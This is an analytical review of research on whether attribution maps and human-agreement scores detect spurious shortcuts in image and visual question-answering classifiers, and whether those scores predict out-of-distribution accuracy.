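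How well attributions reveal a planted shortcut depends on the type of shortcut and on whether the user already suspects it. Attributions usually highlight a small visible tag, but they often do so even when the model doesn't use it. They are much worse at showing diffuse cues such as blur.

### Models with a verified shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background as a cue in one class at a time. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag read "MGH" and marked the pre-puberty class.

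A network trained on these images might still ignore the cue, so they measured its reliance with what they call a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the model didn't assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{score}=P\big(\hat y(x+\text{cue})=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for every cue and class were below 0.1. This gives a clean comparison but makes detection easier than in a real audit, where a model may rely only partly on a cue.

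They tested three types of explanation. The attribution methods were input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation (which drops negative signals when passing gradients back through the network). They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a given prediction.

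### When the user knows the cue

Someone who suspects that a model relies on the tag can look at its attribution maps for tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made the same comparison for normal models, where a high value is a false alarm.

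| Method | Hand, spurious | Hand, normal | Knee, spurious | Knee, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The values for normal models were nearly as high as those for spurious models, with a largest gap of only 0.21, so high values for spurious models don't by themselves show that the methods work. For dogs, the gradient maps of models that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal tag map than those of models that relied on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest values for both spurious and normal models. A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, so a method that responds to those features will highlight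 it whether or not the model relies on it.

Blur caused the opposite error. For models that relied on a blurred background, their maps' similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and task. The maps were always closer to normal models' maps than to the ideal map. The size of this failure is uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays.

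TCAV did better on false alarms, as it didn't flag normal models. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but it also missed the blur. For all three cues, influence functions ranked more training images containing the cue near the top when the test image contained it. However, a common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, also improved when the model used a shortcut, so a user who relied on it would trust the worse model more.

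### Planted cues in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods on classifiers trained to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, and contaminated the test images at the same rate. AUC rose with the contamination rate and was almost perfect at 100%.

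Sun and colleagues mainly measured the fraction of the cue's pixels that fell among the top 10% of attributed pixels. They also measured how much an attribution map changed when they added or removed the cue. SHAP was the best of the five methods they applied to a standard network. It was very good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines. SHAP scores small regions of the image, and Sun and colleagues note that one region can easily cover a whole tag. A long thin line would cross many regions, each of which would also contain a lot of ordinary tissue.

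Attri-Net had the best balance across the three cues. This classifier produces a map for each disease and then predicts from the maps with logistic regression, so the maps are part of the calculation. It was the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not the training data contained it.

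The control behind that last result has a problem, because Sun and colleagues scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the cue. Even a model trained without tags must have reacted to the tag on those images, so a map that highlights it may be correct rather than a false alarm.

A follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), shows how a user might notice a tag without being told about it. The model produces an overall picture of the features it uses to detect each disease. When it was trained on data in which the text "CXR-ROOM1" was added only to images of enlarged hearts, the text was readable in the picture for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the picture for edema, a build-up of fluid. The shortcut had probably spread to edema because the two conditions often occur together.

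### When the user does not know the cue

A shortcut is harder to find when the user doesn't suspect it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models using only images without the cue. If the maps look alike, the user gets no warning. For models that relied on the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods would reliably alert a user.

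The guided backpropagation numbers support this conclusion better than the others do. On Adebayo and colleagues' scale, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so those maps did differ. But the shortcut might not have caused the difference, since two normal models with different random seeds could also have different maps. Adebayo and colleagues don't give a figure for such a pair.

Withholding every image with the cue is also a harsh test, because a hospital's own test images would usually contain the tag about as often as its training images. The user might then see the tag highlighted, but would face the false alarms and would still have to realise that the tag shouldn't affect a diagnosis.

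A study with 200 participants tested what people do with the explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
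|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the spurious model, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rated it below the midpoint. People given influence functions rated the normal and spurious models the same, so their caution may have had little to do with the shortcut. SmoothGrad saliency maps lowered the spurious model's rating by a point, but not enough for people to reject it.

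### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these tests suggest. They first criticised the similarity measures. When they replaced the attribution method with random noise in a toy task, its SSIM with the ideal map was 0.965, even though the noise contained no information about the model. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two images of random noise score below 0.001, which made values around 0.5 look substantial.

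The formula for SSIM suggests a reason for the discrepancy. For maps $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ in SSIM prevent division by zero. If the values in both maps are small compared with these constants, SSIM is close to 1 even when the maps differ. SSIM therefore depends on the maps' scale, so values from different experiments may not be comparable. Comparisons between spurious and normal models within one experiment are safer, although a bad scale can hide differences there too.

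Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and generated explanations from all of them. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a model that relied on the cue, then tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 of each kind. The classifier's accuracy on these test explanations is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 50% is chance.

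They used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table gives the accuracy for integrated gradients. The columns marked "unaffected" include only images without the cue, from classes that never had the cue in training.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected |
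|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The 3dshapes results are striking because people see nothing suspicious in the maps for the unaffected images. Learning a shortcut must have changed the model in a way that affects the maps even where the shortcut is irrelevant. The other two types of explanation, influential training images and concepts, also gave better-than-chance accuracy for every cue.

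This shows that the information exists, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to extract it. The classifier isn't given the cue's location, but it was trained on explanations from 70 models that rely on that cue and 70 that don't. Building it requires data with and without the shortcut, so an auditor must already know what the shortcut is. Anyone with 70 clean models could also simply use one of them. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same cue. A more useful test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then measure whether it detects noise.

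The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the cue. All of the spurious models and none of the normal ones had trained on altered images, which could affect gradients in other ways. A test could separate these explanations by including models that trained on the altered images but learned to ignore the cue.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) also need a clean comparison model in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. To test whether a diagnostic model uses a patient's sex, they train one model on data balanced by sex and another to predict sex. They rank image regions by attribution for all three models and check whether the diagnostic model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's. This can work even for cues that people can't see, such as signs of sex in a brain scan, but the auditor has to name the attribute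 first and have labels for it.

### Detection without a clean model

One alternative is to compare a model's predictions with each other. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that combine an image with text. Their method edits both in ways that change the prediction, and uses these edits to estimate how much the image, the text and their interaction contributed. It then flags predictions where this mix is unusual for the model. They planted a corner marker in 2% of a set of handwritten digits and a hospital marker in 6% of a set of medical images with reports. The method separated predictions that relied on a planted shortcut from the others almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.987 and 1.000.

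Both markers were rare, which favours the method. If most images of a class carried the marker, relying on it would be normal for the model, and the method would flag little. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may look typical.

*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) has a similar limitation. For each class, Dammu and Shah train a small second model to predict the main classifier's mistakes, and use it to map the features that seem reliable. They flag images for which this map differs from the Grad-CAM map. In ImageNet, this revealed a classifier that recognised rackets by the tennis court. But if a cue always accompanies a class, the second model may treat it as reliable. The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test images in each dataset as potentially spurious, and Dammu and Shah didn't measure how many of these flags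 people would confirm.

### Shortcuts that lie on the right objects

In all these tests the cue is separate from the object, so a faithful map of a model that relies on the cue would put attribution outside the object. *GridVQA-X* uses a shortcut without a separate cue. Its images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one training set, all the red squares are to the left of the circle, so a model can ignore "left of" and just count red squares. In the other, some red squares are elsewhere, so the model has to use position.

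The paper trains two models of the same design, one on each set. The shortcut model is 100% accurate on questions like those in its own training set but 49% accurate on the other set. It gets only 8% right on the harder questions that involve two reference objects, but 100% on questions that don't depend on position. This confirms that it can recognise the shapes but has not learned the spatial relation.

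The reference annotation covers the objects needed for the answer, including the blue circle. With MultiViz, a gradient-based method for models that use images and text, the share of attribution inside the annotation was about 0.44 for both models. With MultiSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, it was 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the model that used position, so the wrong model had the higher agreement score. The extra red squares in the second set of images may explain part of the gap, since they draw attribution away from the annotation.

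A more faithful attribution method wouldn't solve the problem. A perfect map of the shortcut model would put all the attribution on the red squares. In the model's own test images, the red squares all lie inside the annotation, so the share of attribution inside the annotation would be 1. Someone could notice that the blue circle got no attribution, or could test the model directly by moving a red square to the other side of the circle.

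### Shortcuts that are missing from the test image

A model can also fail because an expected cue is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep images. Without the squares at test time, the network often mistook sheep for cows. They ran Grad-CAM on one of these mistakes, and it mostly highlighted the sheep. The agreement score for that image would be high, even though the shortcut caused the mistake.

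Their method looks for the cause in the training data. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the network's parameters. They measure how similarly a training image and a test image affect the network by the cosine between their gradients,

$$S=\frac{g(z_{\text{train}})\cdot g(z_{\text{test}})}{\|g(z_{\text{train}})\|\,\|g(z_{\text{test}})\|},$$

and then differentiate $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image. The result is a saliency map of the training image that shows which parts of it matter for this prediction. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

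In a second experiment, Bacha and George varied the strength of the shortcut by putting a patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a three-class task. They then added the patch to test images of ships. As the proportion of patched dog images rose, the network classified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the top attributions in the training images fell on the patch.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is limited because the test image contained no patch. Ordinary attributions might well have shown the problem on a held-out image of a sheep with a red square. The new method still needs the training data and someone to recognise the patch as a shortcut. It is also most useful after a mistake, so it is better suited to diagnosing a failure than to forecasting one.

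### From planted cues to unforeseen failures

The type of cue largely determines the type of error. False positives are most common for small, high-contrast cues, because many methods highlight these cues whether or not the model uses them. False negatives are most common for blur and for relations between objects, which a map of important pixels can't easily show. A method's good results on tags may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would detect a difference between scanners.

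An agreement score has an advantage when the cue is unknown, because any attribution outside the annotation lowers the score, even if nobody anticipated the cue. But the average can hide a rare cue. If the score is 0.70 on ordinary images and 0.20 on the 5% that carry a tag, the average is 0.675, which is hard to distinguish from 0.70 when random seeds and attribution settings also change the score. Inspecting the lowest-scoring images would help, but false alarms are also concentrated among them.

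False alarms increase with the number of features checked. An auditor who already suspects a tag has only one hypothesis to test, but an auditor without a suspect might consider 20 recurring features, one of which is a real shortcut. If the method flags real shortcuts 90% of the time and harmless features 20% of the time, it will flag an average of 3.8 harmless features and 0.9 real shortcuts. The auditor could tell them apart by removing or swapping each flagged feature, as the researchers did to verify their planted cues, but then the evidence would come from that intervention, and attribution would serve only to select which features to test.

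Even a confirmed shortcut predicts failure only if its relation to the label will change. In a planted test, the researcher makes that change, but a hospital usually doesn't know which of its tags, scanners or procedures will be different next year.

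## Correlations across many trained models

Testing whether agreement ranks models by OOD accuracy requires many trained models, each with an agreement score, an ID accuracy and an OOD accuracy. Experiments with planted shortcuts are a poor test because they compare a model that relies heavily on a cue with one that ignores it, and the models people choose between in practice usually differ less.

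In the studies closest to this question, agreement scores separate extreme pairs of models but rank larger sets poorly. The main exception is a behavioural metric, tested under a shift that changed what the images contained.

### From pairs of models to 195

In each pair of models that Bang and colleagues compared, the one with the higher agreement score was also more accurate once the correlation was gone. For one pair, they added a coloured square to the corner of each MNIST digit and trained one network on colours that matched the digit (the shortcut network) and another on random colours. Both were at least 98% accurate when the colours matched, but the shortcut network fell to 46% when the colours were random. The pixel with the largest gradient lay on the digit in 69.9% of test images for the network trained on random colours and in 4.8% for the shortcut network. For the smile classifiers,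 the top Grad-CAM pixel lay on the mouth in 26.3% of images for the model trained on balanced photographs and in 0% for the one trained on biased photographs.

Differences between models without a planted bias can be even larger. Bang and colleagues trained three more smile classifiers on the same balanced data, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. Using more detailed face masks, they found the top pixel on the mouth in 84% of images for one classifier, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which mostly relied on the nose. With a mouth-only annotation, the third classifier would score about as badly as the biased one. With the facial skin as the annotation, all three scored above 99%, so whether the score distinguished them depended on the annotation.

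Bang and colleagues then scored 195 networks trained on ImageNet, with between one million and 200 million parameters and accuracies spanning more than 25 percentage points. They used ImageNet's bounding boxes as the reference annotations. To measure generalisation, they trained a simple classifier on each network's final features, using one example per class from CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs in 100 classes), and recorded its accuracy. Agreement on ImageNet did not correlate with this accuracy.

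They suggest that agreement may reveal biases without predicting how well a model generalises, or that CIFAR-100 may be too easy, in that its small images typically contain a single object, so a network doesn't need to separate objects from their surroundings.

One-shot transfer is also a loose proxy for OOD accuracy. It measures how useful a network's features are for learning new classes, and a network can have useful features even if its original classifier relies on a shortcut. The result is evidence against a general link between agreement and generalisation, but weaker evidence about whether an ImageNet classifier would still recognise a horse in an unusual place.

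### The effect of attribution method and architecture

Some of the differences among the 195 scores have little to do with what the networks rely on. A network's average IoU was between 0 and 0.2 with input gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Changing from IoU to the pointing game mattered much less, since the rankings of networks under the two metrics had a correlation of 0.902.

Architecture also affects the maps. Transformers divide an image into square patches before processing it, and their gradients often form blocks along the patch boundaries. Transformers had lower agreement than convolutional networks, and Bang and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two. A correlation computed over both types could partly reflect the shape of the maps.

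Even among convolutional networks, agreement varied a lot at similar accuracy. Three networks that were 81% to 82% accurate had average IoUs of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. When gradients were used for attribution, the top pixel fell inside the box in 78% of images for a small network with 63% accuracy, compared with 45% for a much larger network with 85% accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that the small network's unfocused maps scored well because ImageNet's boxes tend to be large.

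Question-answering networks show the same dependence on method. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) used three methods to rank the objects in an image by their importance to one network. It tested which answers depended on the relevant objects by removing parts of the image. For answers that did, the match between the ranking and the annotation was 60.9% using the network's attention weights, 29.8% when leaving out one object at a time, and 10.4% using Grad-CAM.

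One way to choose a method is to measure faithfulness first, as Ying and colleagues did. For their main dataset, the best method they compared was keep-one-in, which hides every object except one and records the effect on the output. Removing the objects it ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by an average of 22 percentage points. For SHAP, the drop was only 3 points, even with 1,000 samples per explanation. An agreement score based on SHAP would have provided little information about these networks.

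### Training that raises accuracy but not always agreement

Ying and colleagues ran the most direct test of the ranking claim, using networks that answer questions about images. Most of their results come from UpDn, which uses attention to combine a list of detected objects. They repeated some experiments with LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on large collections of images and text.

To get models that relied on the right objects to different degrees, they trained UpDn with four extra objectives. The sufficiency objective rewards a correct answer when the network receives only the objects people marked as important. The uncertainty objective rewards giving every possible answer the same probability when the network receives only the unimportant objects. The invariance objective penalises attribution on unimportant objects. The alignment objective rewards similarity between the network's attributions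 and human importance scores. VisFIS, their full method, combines all four with the usual training loss.

VisFIS raised OOD accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on CLEVR-XAI, which uses computer-generated scenes. On two sets of real photographs, GQA-101k and VQA-HAT, it raised OOD accuracy from 31.8% to 34.9% and from 28.8% to 31.2%. The gain for LXMERT was smaller, from 73.8% to 74.8%. When Ying and colleagues replaced the CLEVR-XAI annotations with random ones, UpDn's OOD accuracy fell to 33.3%, lower than with ordinary training, so the content of the annotations mattered.

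Agreement didn't follow these gains closely. The table shows the averages for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, where agreement is the rank correlation between human and model importance.

| Training objective added | Agreement | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Invariance, by altering images | 0.143 | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Invariance, by penalising attributions | 0.286 | 71.4% | 38.9% |
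| Uncertainty | 0.086 | 71.3% | 38.3% |
| Sufficiency, with random objects | 0.173 | 71.7% | 39.1% |
| Sufficiency | 0.163 | 71.9% | 40.9% |
| Alignment | 0.372 | 72.0% | 41.6% |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 0.234 | 72.3% | 41.5% |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 0.357 | 72.4% | 41.6% |
| All four (VisFIS) | 0.227 | 72.8% | 43.8% |

The scheme with the best OOD accuracy had lower agreement than ordinary training. Choosing the scheme with the highest agreement would have selected alignment alone, a good choice but 2.2 points below the best OOD accuracy. Choosing by ID accuracy would have selected VisFIS.

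Across these ten rows, agreement correlates with OOD accuracy at about 0.37, and its link with ID accuracy is enough to account for all of that correlation. Agreement correlates with ID accuracy at about 0.41, and ID accuracy correlates with OOD accuracy at about 0.94, so we would expect a correlation of about 0.39 (0.41 × 0.94) through ID accuracy alone. Ten averages are a small sample, but the larger test of individual networks described below shows the same pattern.

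VisFIS's agreement may be low partly because its training acted on gradients, while the scores came from keep-one-in. This mismatch can't fully explain the result, because the alignment scheme also trained on a gradient-based method and its keep-one-in score rose.

### Single answers and whole models

Among individual CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average agreement and test accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19, an interval that includes zero. This seems to conflict with the results for single predictions, where agreement was closely related to correctness when the attributions were faithful.

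The two results are compatible because faithfulness varies between models. Ying and colleagues divided the models into three groups by average agreement and looked at each group's low-agreement predictions. In the group with low average agreement, only 22% of these predictions had attributions in the most faithful category, and 51% had attributions in the least faithful one. Low agreement is a poor guide to whether such answers are right, and many of them were. The share of low-agreement predictions in the most faithful category was 85% in the middle group and 45% in the high group. Low agreement in those cases usually came with a wrong answer.

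A model's average agreement can be low partly because its attributions misrepresent what it does, so the model can be as accurate as one with higher agreement. Averaging over a test set reduces random noise in the attributions, but it doesn't correct for attributions that are less faithful for one model than for another.

This suggests using agreement scores as warnings about individual answers instead. If a user can check that the attributions are faithful, a low score on one answer is a reason to distrust that answer, but a much weaker reason to prefer another model.

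### Forecasting OOD accuracy

The forecasting test on CLEVR-XAI used 90 UpDn models for fitting and held out ten. It also included agreement, faithfulness and average confidence, all computed on ID data. Ying and colleagues repeated the test for three other combinations of network and dataset. Each had 45 models that differed in random seed and training objective, with 40 used for fitting and five held out. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual OOD accuracy on the held-out models.

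| Predictors | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, VQA-HAT | UpDn, GQA-101k | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| Invariance | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.021 | 0.530 | 0.459 | 0.024 |
| ID accuracy | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| ID accuracy and the three metrics above | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| ID accuracy, agreement and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
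| ID accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| Everything | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.768 |

In-distribution accuracy was by far the best single predictor in every column. Adding agreement and faithfulness slightly worsened the forecast in three columns and improved it by 0.014 in the other. The three behavioural RRR metrics followed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.016 on GQA-101k.

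Adding predictors can make a forecast worse because the regression fits accidental patterns in the models it learns from. But on CLEVR-XAI, adding agreement and faithfulness raised the correlation only from 0.870 to 0.875 even on the 90 models used for fitting, so overfitting does not explain the lack of a large benefit. More improvement was possible, since a correlation of 0.863 leaves about a quarter of the variation in OOD accuracy unexplained. Average confidence explained some of that variation for UpDn but not for LXMERT.

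The choice of models may have weakened the RRR metrics' correlations, which might be stronger among ordinarily trained networks. Several training schemes optimised these metrics directly, and a model can do well on one without becoming better at the task. In the network trained only for uncertainty, for example, average confidence on unimportant objects fell from 55% to 4%, an excellent result on that metric, but accuracy on important objects alone fell from 49% to 11%.

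ID accuracy also had limited success, since it ranked the models well but did not predict that accuracy would fall from about 71% to 37%. When Ying and colleagues redrew the CLEVR-XAI split three times, ordinary UpDn models scored 50%, 58% and 59% on the OOD questions, although their ID accuracy hardly changed. The severity of the shift depended on which groups of questions happened to land in the OOD set, which no metric computed on ID data could have detected.

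### Was there anything visual to forecast?

One objection is that Ying and colleagues tested the wrong kind of shift. They changed the mix of question types, which changes how well a question's wording predicts its answer, but they didn't change how objects relate to their backgrounds. For example, a network can learn that the answer to "What sport is this?" is usually "tennis." That shortcut is in the question, so an annotation of the image can't mark it. The theoretical case for agreement requires the shift to change the parts of the image outside the annotation, but much of the change here was not in the image.

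Reich and colleagues tested this on the GQA-101k split. They call an answer grounded if the network keeps it when given only the relevant objects and changes it when given only the irrelevant ones. This metric is based on the network's behaviour rather than on attributions, so it avoids the problem of unfaithful attributions.

Grounding did matter under this shift. For ordinary UpDn models, the published ratios of right to wrong answers imply that about 57% of grounded answers and 53% of ungrounded ones were correct on ID questions, compared with about 44% and 30% on OOD questions. The advantage of grounded answers grew from roughly 5 percentage points to 13.

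But a 13-point advantage for grounded answers makes little difference between models. If those rates stayed fixed, a model with ten more grounded answers per hundred would be 1.3 points more accurate on OOD questions. Other differences between models can easily be larger. MMN, a model that parses the question separately, grounded 18.7% of its ID answers and got 36.5% of OOD questions right, while VisFIS grounded 25.1% and got 33.4% right.

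Unlike the other five models compared, VLR is a rule-based system that looks up the answer among the objects in the image. It grounded 37.6% of its ID answers and got 56.4% of OOD questions right, at least 20 points more than any other model, though its ID accuracy was only two to four points higher. The correlation between ID grounding and OOD accuracy is 0.93 with VLR included and 0.36 without it, so ID grounding distinguished VLR from the other models but was a poor predictor of OOD accuracy among those five.

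Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, then examined how often OOD questions in several benchmarks required grounding. About two-thirds of UpDn's correct OOD answers were ungrounded on a larger version of the GQA split from the VisFIS work, and about three-quarters were ungrounded on the VQA-HAT split. These shares may be too high, because the annotations are incomplete. For example, if a question asks about the colour of a football shirt and only one player is annotated, a model could answer correctly by looking at a teammate. Still, if models can mostly pass a test without grounding, better grounding is unlikely to improve their scores much.

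### A shift that changes the image

Reich and Schultz therefore built a test in which the image matters more. Their networks receive each image as a list of objects, with word vectors for each object's name and attributes, which makes images easy to edit. For a question whose answer is "cat", they changed the cat to a dog, a bird or another animal and left the question unchanged. A network that guesses from the question will now usually be wrong.

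The paper tests five models and also retrains four of them with "infusion", which corrects the object descriptions during training so that the relevant objects always carry accurate information. In the table, grounding is the share of grounded answers on the original images, which someone would know before the shift.

| Model | Infusion | ID accuracy | ID grounding | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
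| LXMERT | No | 42.0% | 30.8% | 13.8% |
| MAC | No | 40.4% | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| UpDn | No | 40.1% | 34.0% | 16.3% |
| MMN | No | 43.1% | 40.1% | 21.1% |
| LXMERT | Yes | 42.2% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| MMN | Yes | 43.8% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| MAC | Yes | 40.8% | 42.8% | 63.9% |
| UpDn | Yes | 41.7% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| VLR | Not applicable | 39.1% | 47.2% | 81.2% |

These results differ sharply from the VisFIS results. Across the nine rows, the correlation with accuracy on the edited images is 0.92 for ID grounding and −0.11 for ID accuracy. VLR had the lowest ID accuracy but the highest accuracy on the edited images. Ranking the four models trained without infusion by ID grounding gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the edited images.

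This strongly supports the objection but does not yet strongly support the ranking claim. There are only nine averages, and eight of them come from four designs, each trained twice. Much of the correlation comes from infusion, which raised both grounding and accuracy. Among the four infused models, the correlation is only about 0.36. Models with similar grounding can also differ greatly in robustness. MMN without infusion grounded 40.1% of its answers and LXMERT with infusion 41.4%, but their accuracies on the edited images were 21% and 59%.

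The edited images also suit this metric unusually well, since Reich and Schultz designed them to require grounding. A researcher who expects the objects in an image to change while the questions stay the same has good reason to measure grounding. Because grounding is a behavioural metric, the result doesn't show that attributions would have ranked the same models equally well. The attribution methods that Reich and colleagues compared on UpDn gave such different results that the ranking would probably depend on the method chosen.

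### Click maps and ImageNet accuracy

The largest comparisons of model and human importance use photographs that people annotated by clicking. In *ClickMe*, an online game, players reveal the parts of an image that would help their partner, a neural network, recognise the object. Averaging the clicks of many players gives a map of how important each part is to people. These maps tend to favour the faces of animals and the functional parts of tools, and are more selective than ImageNet's bounding boxes.

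Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. They averaged the per-image rank correlations and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

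DenseNet121, a 2016-era convolutional network, had the highest agreement score, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison at 85.8%, had an agreement of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classifies images from small local patches and was only 63% accurate.

Most photographers put the subject near the centre, so Fel and colleagues also scored a single average click map against every image. This map contains no information about the particular image or any network, yet only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than it did.

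Transformers and convolutional networks produce different gradient patterns, so the trade-off could have come from fine-grained noise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes this less likely, because the trade-off remained when the maps were made 16 times smaller. Shrinking the maps averages out small patterns, though it wouldn't remove every difference between architectures.

Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations. Networks may have become better than people at ImageNet by finding useful features that people don't use, or they may have become better at exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. These explanations imply opposite effects on OOD accuracy, but the comparison can't distinguish them because it measures accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images. If networks with high ID accuracy on ImageNet usually have high OOD accuracy too, as other, later comparisons suggest, then ranking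 recent networks by click-map agreement could favour the less robust ones.

### Harmonised models

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to agree with the click maps, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. Let $g$ be the network's gradient map and $h$ the human map. Training minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\big\|\,z(P_i(g))^+-z(P_i(h))^+\big\|_2+\text{classification loss}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

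Here $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the maps have to match in both outline and detail. The function $z$ subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in scale. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which restricts the comparison to the more important regions.

Agreement rose a lot in all four networks trained this way. For a vision transformer, it went from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy also improved by 4%. Accuracy rose in two of the others and barely changed in the fourth. A network can therefore agree more with people without losing accuracy, at least on in-distribution images, despite the trade-off among ordinary networks.

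*Learning what and where to attend* (2018) introduced the click maps and used them to supervise an added attention module, which improved ImageNet accuracy. Applying the maps directly to the features of a network without that module didn't help.

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, extended the comparison to robustness, but only adversarial robustness. They attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the size of the smallest change that altered each prediction. They also measured how closely each attack's pattern matched the click map, which is similar to testing whether the networks are most sensitive to the parts of the image that people use.

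Larger attacks were needed to fool more accurate networks (the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and attack size was 0.70), but those attacks matched the click maps less (a correlation of −0.53 with accuracy). The match was 0.38 for a network with 79% accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at almost 90%. Among ordinary networks, then, those that agreed more with people tended to be easier to attack.

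Harmonised networks did better on both measures. The average attack on a harmonised ResNet50, a common convolutional network, had a size of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for a version trained specifically to resist attacks, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. So the correlation across existing networks had the opposite sign to the effect of training. The ranking claim can fail where the causal claim holds, because ordinary networks differ in many ways besides how much they agree with people.

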